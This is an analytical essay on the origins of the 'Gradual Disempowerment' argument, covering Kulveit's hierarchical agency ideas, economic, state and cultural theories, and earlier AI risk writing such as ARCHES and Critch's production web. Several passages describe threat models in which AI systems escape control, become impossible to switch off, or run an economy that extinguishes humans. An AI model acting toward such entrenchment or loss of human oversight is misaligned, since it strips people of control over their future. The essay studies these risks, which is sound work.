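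At the time, they put high-level decisions in organisations in the human period, and chess and Go in the AI period. Programming, trading and visual art were arguably in the cyborg period, and global supply chains had been in it for decades. Some domains might skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

One commenter suggested a way to tell the human, cyborg and AI periods apart. Suppose you have $1,000 to divide between human and AI labour on a project. In the human period, you should spend it all on people. In the cyborg period, you should spend some on each, even if the price of one changed tenfold. In the AI period, you should spend it all on AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse.

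The commenter wasn't sure how to classify a well-aligned AI that does all the work but still depends on people to tell it what they want. This case is a problem for any argument that obsolescence leads to disempowerment. Most shareholders would be bad at running the companies they own, but they still receive dividends and vote on the board. The three periods describe how useful people are at a task, so they don't by themselves show that people who become useless at it also lose their say over it.

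Kulveit and Hadshar were more interested in the order of the transitions. If AI improves coordination and manufacturing first, people might use fairly narrow systems to bargain over how much power later systems may have, and a coalition might become strong enough to enforce the bargain. Here they referred to Drexler's "Paretotopia", a future in which almost everyone gains so much from cooperating that they prefer it to conflict. If cultural evolution and AI research come first, events would be harder to predict. Governments might nationalise the leading laboratories, or an ideology might spread that treats giving up power to AI as virtuous.

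People could therefore reduce the danger by automating some things before others, such as coordination before power, or alignment research before other AI research. Kulveit and Hadshar doubted that anyone could plan the whole route, so they put more weight on the ability to correct course. They expected the best chance to do so during the cyborg periods, when people working with AI would be more powerful than people had ever been. After that, "it may be too late to change trajectories".

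*Cyborg Periods* also includes culture, which is absent from the 2022 footnote. In early 2023 AI systems already influenced which ideas spread but invented very few. Kulveit and Hadshar compared this to the long period in which farmers bred better crops without being able to edit genes. They thought most cultural change might eventually move from brains to computers, where different ideas would succeed. They also noted that the domains affect each other. For example, automated persuasion could shape research by making some lines of thought unpopular.

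Readers of the paper may recognise several of its themes in *Cyborg Periods*, and a commenter linked to it in the paper's LessWrong discussion on 4 February 2025, five days after the paper was posted there. But in 2023 Kulveit and Hadshar were describing a race between capabilities. They didn't discuss why a government or a company treats people well, so they couldn't say what would happen to that treatment in an AI period.

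### Warnings in the Czech press

By then, Kulveit was stating the conclusion more bluntly in Czech. In April 2023 he wrote for an English-speaking audience about a year of interviews with newspapers, radio and television. According to one machine-translated headline, he warned that in some possible futures "the influence of people on decision-making will gradually decrease to zero".

In one of the interviews he contrasted this with the view that a large system would escape and perhaps kill everyone at once. He thought a continuous loss of control was more likely. Without any dramatic event, people would reach a point where they no longer understood the world and couldn't influence it. Or they might be quite happy with a false picture of the world and decide nothing. He also pointed out that people could in theory shut down the New York Stock Exchange, but in practice enough people would always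 defend it. An AI system that was sufficiently entangled in human affairs might be just as hard to switch off.

This is the gradual disempowerment argument without the name. However, Kulveit's explanation to journalists was mainly about intelligence. He compared people to chimpanzees, who can't imagine most of the ways humans could harm them or what a tranquilliser dart does. The comparison explains how a cleverer system could beat us, but not why institutions that people built, and still nominally run, would stop serving them.

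Kulveit came closer to that question when he discussed Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta. LeCun had argued that AI was a manageable problem because humanity already controls other intelligent systems, for instance by regulating corporations. Kulveit answered that it is worrying when a vice-president of Meta takes comfort from our ability to align corporations.

### The argument of May 2024

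The explanation came in Kulveit's interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP. Filan asked why hierarchical agency mattered for AI alignment and existential safety. Kulveit first talked about AI systems that receive conflicting instructions, and then turned to how institutions develop. Put in order, his argument was roughly this:

1. Corporations and states do much of their thinking with human brains.
2. They treat people fairly well, to a large extent because they need those brains and because the people concerned have some bargaining power.
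3. As AI becomes more powerful at various kinds of thinking, corporations and states can gradually move their thinking onto it and continue to be agents.
4. Human brains then become less useful to them, and individual people lose bargaining power.
5. Therefore, corporations and states will by default treat people less well.

The new step is the claim that good treatment depends on need. Kulveit presented it as an intuition and invited Filan to take the position of a corporate agent, which has some reason to be nice to people because it is "running your cognition on them". Similarly, a software company may offer its engineers generous parental leave because they could easily find work elsewhere. It may bear its cleaners no ill will but still hire them through a contractor that offers none, because it could replace them within a week.

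Companies can have reasons to treat their staff well besides needing their work. Managers may care about their staff, and laws may require decent conditions whatever the managers feel. Kulveit said only that a lot of the niceness is instrumental. But the other reasons also depend on human labour more than they seem to. If a company automates a manager's job, it loses the manager's sympathy too, unless somebody has built an AI system with something equivalent.

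Kulveit supported his claim that institutions can change substrate by arguing that the change has already begun. Corporations run on a mixture of human thought, spreadsheets and other computing, and he saw no reason why the proportions couldn't keep shifting. Filan remarked that an institution is still made of people and that we deal with it by dealing with them. Kulveit replied that it could be made of both people and AI systems.

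Later in the interview, he used the example of a lawsuit to make a different point. When you sue someone, the court's procedures are meant to make many personal details irrelevant, so you don't need to know what kind of coffee the judge likes. To the extent that an institution's behaviour depends on its procedures and not on who carries them out, it could survive the replacement of its staff.

An automated company could drift so far from its old aims that we'd hesitate to call it the same agent. Even then, people would be no better off if the powerful agent that had stopped needing them was a different one. The assumption that the agent survives mainly explains how people could lose influence without a coup, because they already work for and buy from the company that ends up indifferent to them.

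The interview is less convincing on whether institutions would make the change. Kulveit argued that a corporation could move its thinking to AI in some smooth takeoffs, but he and Filan didn't discuss what would push firms and governments to do this, or what would happen to those that refused.

Earlier in the conversation, Kulveit had returned to his example of the cult, whose members often approve of what they are doing, so someone who looked only at their preferences would see no problem. His favourable example was a well-functioning family, which has some agency as a family and also leaves its members more capable than they would be alone. Filan summed up the ideal as agency that flows down as well as up. An automated corporation would fail differently from a cult, which needs its members' devotion and works hard to get it. The corporation would have less and less use for anybody.

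Kulveit said that to avoid this outcome, we'd probably want to specify how a composite system more capable than people could be nice to individuals who are no longer useful to it. The warning was one of several examples of why a theory of hierarchical agency was worth having. He also had a related question in mind that could be tested with board games. If a position favours one side when two players of a given strength play it, does it still favour that side when both players are stronger? He wanted to know whether agreements among agents with limited powers of thought survive when those limits change. The present bargain between people and their institutions is one such agreement, and AI could relax the limits for one side much more than the other.

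### Norway and Australia

Kulveit supported the argument by comparison with countries rich in natural resources. He said these countries tend to be less democratic, and one explanation is that their governments depend less on their people. In Western democracies, people are the most important resource. Where the wealth comes from diamonds or oil, individuals are less useful to the state, so they have less bargaining power and, on average, the state treats them worse.

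Filan objected that there seemed to be a lot of exceptions. He said that Norway has "tons of oil" and seems basically fine, and that Australia has few people and many huge mines but is relatively democratic. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions before the resource wealth arrived, and that the order might matter. He still expected a correlation across countries, and he didn't think individual cases were much evidence about whether the mechanism was sensible.

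Kulveit is right that two counterexamples can't refute a claim about averages, but his explanation of them gives optimists an argument. If good institutions protect people when the institutions come first, then the democracies where AI is now spreading are in Norway's position. They have long had courts, elections and a free press, and by Kulveit's account they might keep them.

The best reply is probably that oil replaces much less than AI could. The Norwegian state can live partly on oil revenue, but it still needs Norwegians to teach, police the streets, staff the ministries and run the oil platforms. Its institutions came before the oil, and people have staffed them ever since. Norway is therefore good evidence that institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but much weaker evidence about a government that could also do without their work. Neither man made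 this point in the interview. It also means that resource-rich states in general are an imperfect guide to what AI would do.

### What the paper added

Much of the paper's argument was in place by May 2024, but the coverage is uneven.

| Claim in the 2025 paper | Kulveit's version in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Societal systems are fairly well aligned with people now, with no guarantee that this will last | Present, for corporations and states |
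| Both deliberate human action and the systems' need for people keep them aligned | Need and bargaining power only; no separate account of voting or boycotts |
| Both kinds of alignment weaken as the systems rely less on people | Present for need; the comparison with resource-rich states hints at the rest |
| AI may pursue harmful incentives that already exist more effectively than people did | Absent |
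| Misalignment in one system worsens it in others | Absent |
| People probably end up disempowered, perhaps permanently | People are "not very powerful"; no argument that this would be permanent |

The 2025 paper also explains why institutions would make the change, citing competition between firms and the low cost of copying a trained system, among other pressures. It also considers people as customers, which the earlier argument did not. In the interview, Kulveit described people as the parts that do an institution's thinking, but a company also needs people to buy what it makes. A firm with no employees would still have to please human customers as long as they had most of the money.

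Kulveit had been thinking about culture for longer than about companies or states. He called people a substrate for ideas in 2018, and *Cyborg Periods* lists cultural evolution among the domains that matter most. But the argument he gave Filan covered only corporations and states. Culture became the third system in 2025, and The Decoder's *Study warns* reported the danger as one to the economy, culture and nation-states. The same reasoning applies fairly well to culture. Ideas have always needed human minds to carry them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, that limit weakens.

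Mutual reinforcement also had a forerunner in *Cyborg Periods*, where Kulveit and Hadshar observed that changes in one domain affect the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* turns this observation into a reason to expect that corrections will fail. This is a better answer to Filan than Kulveit had in their interview, where the explanation was that good institutions protected Norway. If companies can use their profits from automation to weaken such institutions, having built them first may not be enough. The strength of that pressure is still a conjecture, and Norway's institutions held even though its oil companies also had money.

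The paper's largest addition is the claim of existential catastrophe. Filan had asked about existential safety, and Kulveit called his scenario a risk, but he didn't argue that people could never recover from it. The comparison with resource-rich states couldn't have shown that. People in badly governed oil states usually survive, and they sometimes overthrow their governments, in part because soldiers and oil workers can refuse to obey. The paper has to argue that with AI, no one's refusal to obey would matter anymore.

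## Which older accounts of economies, states and cultures does the paper rest on?

Much of what *Gradual Disempowerment* added to Kulveit's earlier argument came from economists, political scientists and scholars of cultural evolution. In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues write that they are "generalizing the argument from previous work" on single systems. They name a paper on AI and inequality by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, and one on "machine culture" by Levin Brinkmann and others. This is better evidence of influence than an ordinary citation, because they explain how their argument relates to the earlier ones. Their account of states draws on an older literature about war and taxation.

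These works explain how people respond to incentives, or how competition lets some practices spread while others die out. Almost none of them treats an economy, a state or a culture as an agent.

### Workers, machines and Malthus

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Each extra machine adds to output but also makes labour more plentiful, which lowers wages and raises the return on traditional capital such as factories. In the long run, firms can produce as much labour as they like. Growth is then limited by whatever they can't produce, such as land, and whoever owns it receives all the gains.

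Korinek and Stiglitz don't regard this as a disaster. If machines did all the farming and the gains went to landowners, a government could tax the land without reducing the amount of it, and use the money to make everybody better off. They leave the politics of such a tax out of their paper, though they say in a footnote that this may be the harder question. Kulveit and colleagues take up that question by asking whether a government that no longer needed its citizens would still share the proceeds with them.

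The last part of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper is closer to gradual disempowerment. They suppose that people do not or cannot own the most advanced AI systems, which therefore act for themselves. They then apply Thomas Malthus's theory that scarce resources limit population. Humans and AI systems both use resources to produce goods and to reproduce. AI systems get rapidly better at both, while raising a human takes about as much food and housing as before. At first people benefit, because AI systems are productive and mostly compete for things like silicon that people hardly use. Later AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford them. The human population can shrink without anyone starving, if more and more people decide they can't afford children.

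The scenario of absolute disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' paper closely resembles this one, so it matters whether people would lose ownership of AI. If they kept it, the machines' earnings would still belong to people, however unequally. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of systems somewhat more intelligent than themselves, since the most intelligent haven't always determined property rights. But if the gap became very large, they expect people to have as much success enforcing property rights as a two-year-old would against adults.

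Their remedy is a kind of human "reservation". The law would prevent people from selling their land and other scarce factors to AI systems and give them permanent rights to a flow of energy. Without a ban, people would be tempted to sell, because AI systems could wait longer for returns and could outbid any human buyer. The remedy therefore depends on the state continuing to protect people from sales they would like to make.

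Korinek and Stiglitz treat the economy as a set of prices and incentives in which people and AI systems are the agents. They come closer to Kulveit's picture in one aside, where they count Apple and Google as "artificially intelligent entities". They suggest that an observer from another planet might not be able to tell whether these companies control us or we control them.

### How much of the economy goes to people?

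The paper puts consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and labour at about 60%. The first figure is roughly right, but the second holds up less well. Consumer spending was 67.9% of GDP in 2024, according to the table *Shares of gross domestic product* in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. It was lower for most of the post-war period, at about 59–61% from 1951 to 1981, and it fell to 48.4% in 1944, when much of the economy was producing for the war. An economy can evidently devote a much smaller share of its output to what consumers want while still depending on people as workers and soldiers.

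The second figure is less secure. Workers in US nonfarm business received 65% of its output in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab) and still received 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). By the third quarter of 2026 their share was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues used a series for the whole economy, and nonfarm business accounts for only about 76% of GDP, so the levels aren't directly comparable. But a fall of almost eleven points in 26 years makes it hard to treat labour's share as a constant.

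Labour's share of income began falling long before the AI boom, so the decline may not be the beginning of gradual disempowerment. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) connected an earlier record low with the boom and with workers' weaker bargaining position since the pandemic. But in 2014 the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman had already documented a fall in labour's share across much of the world, and attributed about half of it to cheaper investment goods, such as computers. That resembles the mechanism in the paper, but with much simpler machines.

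American businesses also still need workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked in nonfarm business were 0.2% higher than a year earlier, and that hourly pay had risen 1.0% after inflation. People's share of income doesn't necessarily fall when labour's share does, because people also receive dividends, rents and interest. Consumer spending was a larger share of GDP in 2024 than in the 1950s, even though labour's share had fallen. These figures fit the relative disempowerment of workers better than the disempowerment of humanity.

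### The market as a machine

In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Leggett went much further than the economists and argued that the market is already a superintelligent agent. He reasoned that anything that turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules is a computer, whether or not it is made of silicon, and that a market qualifies because it turns supply and demand into an allocation of goods. He called markets, states and corporations agents, and quoted Thomas Hobbes's description of the state as an "artificial man".

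According to Leggett, three features give corporate capitalism a single purpose, a return on capital. Limited liability means most shareholders care only about their returns. Company law requires managers to put shareholders first, so an employee who pursues other priorities risks losing their job. The companies that earn the highest returns attract more capital and expand at the expense of the rest. He then checked this "corporate market machine" against the drives that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have, and found that it had all of them. For instance, it protects itself by buying political influence, and it acquires resources because growth requires them.

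Leggett concluded that the machine assigns no value to human welfare except where welfare is necessary for returns. Kulveit and colleagues call that exception implicit alignment. They think it has protected people fairly well until now, while Leggett thought the machine was almost certainly an existential threat already. His evidence that the machine has a single purpose is weak, since managers have considerable discretion and he admits that states protect human welfare to some degree. But the argument about selection doesn't require the market to be an agent. If investors reliably move their money away from companies that keep unnecessary staff, there will be fewer such companies.

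### Why rulers bargained

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how rulers came to depend on their subjects. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which covers about a thousand years of history, he argued that European rulers were almost always at war or preparing for it, and needed money and soldiers. Their subjects resisted, sometimes by rebelling, so rulers made concessions, including legal rights and representative assemblies. Tilly didn't claim that these pressures always led to representation. Rulers relied heavily on force in Russia, where there was little commerce to tax, while merchants in the Dutch Republic had the money and much of the power.

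Later scholars have questioned parts of this story. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* disputes the link between foreign competition and heavier taxation, arguing that rulers with rivals at home will take as much as they can anyway. This hardly affects the case for gradual disempowerment, which relies only on the second half of Tilly's argument, that rulers made concessions because they needed revenue. A more serious problem is that the bargain may be specific to Europe. Spruyt, in *War trade and state formation*, points out that states elsewhere formed much faster, under strong outside pressure and in very different conditions for trade and security. If a country inherited its parliament from a colonial power, its government may never have struck the bargain that AI is supposed to undo.

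In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi studied why people pay taxes, using cases that ranged from the Roman Republic to modern Australia. She assumed that rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can, within limits set by their bargaining power, the cost of collection and how much they care about the future. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive, so rulers do better if most people pay without being forced. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay as long as they believe the government will keep its side of the bargain and other people are paying too, and the government punishes those who don't pay.

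Her account suggests that AI could weaken citizens' position even before it replaces their work. If software made it cheap to find every unpaid tax bill, a government would need less goodwill from taxpayers to collect the same amount. The agents in her account are rulers and taxpayers, and the state is the arrangement between them.

### Rentier states and the resource curse

In *The Rentier State* (1987), their edited volume about the Arab world, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory of states that hardly need to collect taxes. Beblawi defined a rentier state by four features: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people help to generate them, and the government is their main recipient. The government then spends money on its citizens instead of taxing them, so they have less reason to demand a say in return.

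A state that lived on AI profits would resemble an oil monarchy in some ways, since few people would be needed to produce its income. But if the money came from domestic companies, the government would have to collect it from them, and by Tilly's reasoning it would bargain with their owners, much as the Dutch Republic did with its merchants. The state would then be less independent than an oil monarchy, though the bargaining would do little for people who don't own the companies.

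Kulveit had used resource-rich states to support his argument before the paper appeared, and political scientists have tested the pattern many times. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that states that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, after controlling for income, earlier regime type and other factors, and that the relationship wasn't confined to the Middle East. He also found some support for the rentier explanation and evidence that oil wealth pays for repression.

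Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with and without oil differ in too many other ways. A country may have had weak institutions for centuries, and its oil exports may look large partly because it never developed other industries. So in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they tracked individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared each country's path with those of resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no general tendency towards authoritarianism, and in many of their tests resources were associated with more democracy.

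Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argued that the curse began only around the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so oil had done much less to reduce governments' dependence on taxpayers. In the later period, oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely. This reconciliation is plausible and fits the theory, since oil's effect should depend on whether the money reaches the government. However, Ross and Andersen chose the dividing line after the earlier results were known.

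The evidence on oil revenue mostly concerns autocracies that stay autocratic. In a 2015 review of the literature, Ross concluded that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments more durable. The argument Kulveit and colleagues make also requires established democracies to become less responsive. The research gives reasonable support to the idea that revenue from sources other than taxpayers helps rulers resist demands for power, but much less to the idea that it takes power away from people who already have it.

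### Competition between states

*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that competition pushes states towards the internal structures that make the best use of the available technology. States that treat their citizens well have an advantage when mass armies and educated workers win wars, but that advantage may disappear if AI supplies both the soldiers and the workers. A democracy that decided to keep relying on its citizens could then find it difficult to do so.

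Some historical evidence supports this kind of selection. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states prevailed over other forms of organisation partly because their institutions made them more competitive. Their reforms of such things as weights and measures accompanied a greater capacity for war. *Technological change and the international system* finds that, over two hundred years, states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among them, because governments wanted to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion.

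These studies are evidence that states would adopt AI under pressure, but they don't show that adopting it makes a state less representative, which depends on what the technology does. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which Kulveit and colleagues don't cite, names three things that could in principle stop this competitive pressure from taking the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders. A state that could easily defend itself could keep people in charge even if that made it less efficient than its neighbours.

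### Ideas that spread at their hosts' expense

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the theory that culture evolves somewhat as genes do. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used mathematical models to study how cultural variants, such as a farming technique or a norm about family size, become more or less common. Copying others is usually helpful because it saves people from having to work everything out for themselves. But people copy teachers, priests and friends as well as parents, and a variant that spreads this way can become common even if those who adopt it have fewer descendants as a result.

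A simplified example shows how. Suppose half the adults in a town favour small families and have one child each, and the other half have two each. One third of the children then have parents who favour small families. If every child copied its parents, support for small families would fall from 50% to 33%. Now suppose that each child has an even chance of copying a parent or a teacher, and that 80% of teachers favour small families, perhaps because people with fewer children have more time to train. In the next generation, the share is

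½ × ⅓ + ½ × 0.8 ≈ 0.57.

Support for this view rises to 57%, although the people who hold it have half as many children as their neighbours. A small family is not necessarily bad. The example shows only that a variant can spread even when its holders have fewer children than other people.

Boyd and Richerson's theory doesn't require variants to have goals, and neither does Richard Dawkins's account of genes in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). The book describes how genes can benefit from effects outside the body that carries them, as when a parasite alters its host's behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues cite it for the point that natural selection favours whatever gets copied, and that the welfare of organisms matters only if it affects copying.

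Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture* (2023), argued that machines now take part alongside people in every stage of cultural evolution. AI systems produce new variants, such as strategies in board games and works of visual art. Chatbots pass on knowledge and habits of speech. Recommendation algorithms influence which variants people see and therefore which spread. Much of this could be useful, since Go players, for example, can learn better moves from a program. Kulveit and colleagues turn this account into a warning by asking what happens if culture comes to depend on people at fewer and fewer of these stages.

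In his essays on cultural drift, the economist Robin Hanson argues that modern cultures are likely to drift in harmful directions even without AI. He claims that the world once had many small cultures, and that those with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear. In his account, modern societies have merged into a few large cultures, their norms change faster than before, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. He regards falling birth rates as a leading example of harmful drift. Others see low birth rates largely as the result of people getting what they want, so birth rates are a contested measure of whether a culture is working.

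Hanson's argument, if right, casts doubt on the claim that culture serves people because it depends on them, and so do Boyd and Richerson's models. A culture can't survive without human minds, but it can make people miserable for a long time. Its dependence on people protects them less than a government's dependence on productive workers does.

### Can a group be an agent?

The most developed philosophical case for treating organisations as agents is *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit. Their main argument is that a group can't always form consistent beliefs by taking them directly from its members.

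Suppose three company directors agree to replace their staff with an AI system if, and only if, the system is reliable and the savings exceed the costs. They judge the matter as follows:

| | The system is reliable | The savings exceed the costs | Replace the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

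Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, whether majority voting or any other, can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members equally, handle every proposition in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent result. If the board votes on the two conditions and then accepts what they imply, it will replace the staff even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' in ways that make it useful to treat the group as an agent of its own.

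The main objection to treating a group as an agent is that its members do everything the group is said to do. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) that we can analyse statements about what an institution does as statements about what its members do and intend, in the roles they have accepted. In the example, three directors chose a procedure and followed it, so there may be no need for a fourth agent with its own opinion. List and Pettit accept that a group consists only of its members and what they do, but they reply, much as Kulveit would, that treating the group as an agent often predicts its behaviour better.

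One can also explain what large institutions do without giving them goals. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes markets, elections and bureaucracies as ways of condensing more information than anyone could handle into something people can use, such as a price or an election result. This fits markets better than List and Pettit's theory does, because a market, unlike most companies and governments, has no procedure for forming a consistent view.

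*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't cite *Group Agency*, and it's unclear whether any of the paper's authors has cited the book elsewhere. Kulveit took his test for a superagent from Dennett's intentional stance, which List and Pettit also use, so the resemblance between their views may come from Dennett.

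## What did the co-authors and earlier AI risk writers contribute?

David Krueger, one of the six authors, had co-written a report on a related danger in 2020. Several other writers on AI risk had also described people losing control slowly and without a coup, and Kulveit and colleagues quote or summarise many of them in their related work section. These precedents suggest a possible rival account, in which *Gradual Disempowerment* descends mainly from AI risk writing and Kulveit's interest in hierarchical agency had little to do with it. This account explains the economic part of the argument well, because most of that part was in print by 2021, but it explains the parts about states and culture less well.

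The influence of hierarchical-agency thinking is hard to separate from that of earlier AI risk writing, since Kulveit worked in both areas. Before he co-founded ACS, he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed. According to AXRP, he worked there on AI alignment and existential risk. An idea from AI risk writing could therefore have reached the paper through Kulveit as easily as through a co-author.

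### Krueger and the multi/multi setting

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually known as ARCHES, Andrew Critch and Krueger considered how twenty-nine areas of technical research might each help humanity survive AI. They sorted the problems by how many people and how many AI systems were involved. In the single/single setting, one person delegates work to one AI system. In the multi/multi setting, many people or organisations with different interests delegate work to many AI systems. The first word refers to the people, so a parliament that shares one AI adviser is a multi/single case.

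To safely let an AI system run the irrigation, a farmer has to understand roughly what the system will do, be able to instruct it, and be able to take back control. Critch and Krueger call these comprehension, instruction and control. But if every farmer in a valley has such a system and they all draw on the same river, the river may run dry even though each system does exactly what its owner wants.

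Critch and Krueger expected the first situation to turn into the second quickly. Once one person can delegate to a powerful AI system, other people will want a share in it or will build their own. This multiplicity thesis, as they called it, gave them a reason to think that solving the single/single problem wouldn't be enough. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't prevent gradual disempowerment.

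ARCHES also discusses what happens when people stop being useful. Critch and Krueger were mainly worried about "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity couldn't stop. They listed several social conditions that would make people more likely to deploy misaligned prepotent AI. One is economic displacement, in which people no longer produce enough to have much bargaining power. Another is enfeeblement, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills they need to look after themselves.

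By 2020, Krueger had written about two important parts of the 2025 argument. But in ARCHES, displacement and enfeeblement only make a catastrophe more likely, and the catastrophe is the deployment of an unstoppable AI system. In the 2025 paper, the loss of bargaining power is enough to cause a catastrophe without such a system.

Kulveit's group, ACS, knew this work well. Its 2022 announcement listed Critch and Krueger's "multi-multi" programme first among the approaches closest to its own. That statement is better evidence of a connection than a resemblance between two texts, though ACS described only a similarity and didn't say it had drawn on the programme. It was also describing its general plan to study several alignment problems at once, not hierarchical agency in particular. The two ideas would differ in how they treat an association that the farmers formed to buy and run the irrigation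 systems for them. Critch and Krueger could count the association as one more stakeholder. Kulveit would also ask what the association wants from its members and what it might do to them.

### The production web

Critch turned the multi/multi setting into a story in a LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many actors hold power, as opposed to one. The story is about companies, and in outline it goes like this:

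1. Several firms sell software that analyses a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. It spreads through almost every industry and replaces people at every level, including chief executives.
3. Companies that automate less fall behind their competitors.
4. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and supply each other with materials, machines and services. Critch called this network the production web. People find it increasingly hard to understand what the companies are doing, and so to regulate them.
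5. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival. But the companies' facilities are by then everywhere, well defended, and tied up with basic needs such as food.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the atmosphere. People die out.

In Critch's story, nobody plans to harm anyone, and no single AI system takes over. The story also contains the idea that Kulveit and colleagues later called implicit alignment. Critch wrote that the companies' activities benefit people less and less "with no further need for the companies to appease humans". Three years later, Kulveit told AXRP that corporations are nice to people largely because they need people.

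This is the best evidence for the rival account, but Critch made the point in half a sentence near the end of a story and didn't build a general argument on it. He didn't ask why companies serve people now, or whether the same explanation holds for governments, which in his story mostly fail to regulate the companies. Kulveit added the idea that a government might lose its own reasons to look after people.

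Critch also explained why persuading or replacing any one company would do little to fix the problem. He used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that leads to the same result whoever carries it out. If one company in the production web keeps its human managers, its competitors take its customers, and the web continues as before.

Kulveit reached a similar conclusion by treating a company as an agent that can outlast a change of substrate. Critch's term was meant to avoid the question of agency, so a reader of his post doesn't need to decide whether the production web, or any company in it, is an agent. If the 2025 argument works equally well in Critch's terms, it depends less on hierarchical agency than Kulveit's own history suggests.

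Paul Christiano objected to the production web in the comments. He thought the story described an alignment failure, because AI systems that really served the companies' owners would help them see what was coming and keep control. Critch thought the failure could come from how the companies interact, even if each served its owners. The same disagreement matters for gradual disempowerment, and the irrigation example shows why it's hard to settle. With good advice, each farmer would know that the river is running dry, but a farmer who cuts back alone loses the harvest and barely helps the river. The advice is useful only if it also helps the farmers reach and enforce an agreement.

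Critch told the production web story again with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023). *TASRA* classifies the large-scale harms that AI could do to society by who is responsible, and whether those people acted together and on purpose. The story illustrates the first category, in which nobody in particular is to blame. Kulveit and colleagues draw on this version in their 2025 paper and don't list the 2021 post among their references.

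### Critch's forecast

In October 2024, three months before the paper appeared, Critch estimated the probability of a scenario he called extinction by industrial dehumanisation in *My Motivation and Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, an essay on why he had gone into healthcare technology. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can do roughly everything people can, and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity would survive this stage but gradually hand over control of the Earth and die out from some mixture of pollution, exhausted resources and war.

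This would happen because companies had automated enough industries to sustain an economy without people. Critch expected most of the risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

By his figures, humanity has a 15% chance of survival. He gave it a 65% chance of getting through the first stage and a 50% chance of getting through but dying out later. If humanity did get through the first stage, its chance of dying out later would therefore be 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%. These are one person's judgements and he didn't derive them from a model, but they show that someone in the field considered the slow route to extinction more likely than the fast one before *Gradual Disempowerment* existed.

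Critch hoped that industries devoted to human beings, such as healthcare, could keep part of the economy serving human needs. This proposal is more specific than most of those in the paper, and so is his account of how people would die. But both are mainly about industry, and he left open how elections, laws and beliefs would change as industries did.

David Duvenaud said in his 80,000 Hours interview that there was a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. His figure covers both sudden and gradual disasters, and he didn't divide it between them. It also includes outcomes in which people survive in some form, so it can't be compared directly with Critch's.

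### Slow competition and other ways to lose

Before Critch, Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that competition could destroy what people care about. In one of the disasters he called "whimpers", evolution among future beings gradually eliminates the traits that make life worthwhile because those traits don't help anyone compete. Kulveit and colleagues share this concern about competition, but Bostrom's scenario doesn't depend on governments and markets needing people, and it could take place long after AI had transformed those institutions.

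The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a much wider audience with *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He described situations in which everyone has to give up something they value to compete, although they would all be better off if nobody did. He named the force behind them Moloch, after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander gave four reasons why competition hadn't already ruined everything: people sometimes have more resources than they need, exploitation has physical limits (even a slave has to eat and sleep), companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken most of these protections, for example by making workers unnecessary.

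The second and third protections are close to implicit and explicit alignment. Alexander didn't separate them the way Kulveit and colleagues do, and he was writing about competition of every kind, from arms races to the origins of agriculture.

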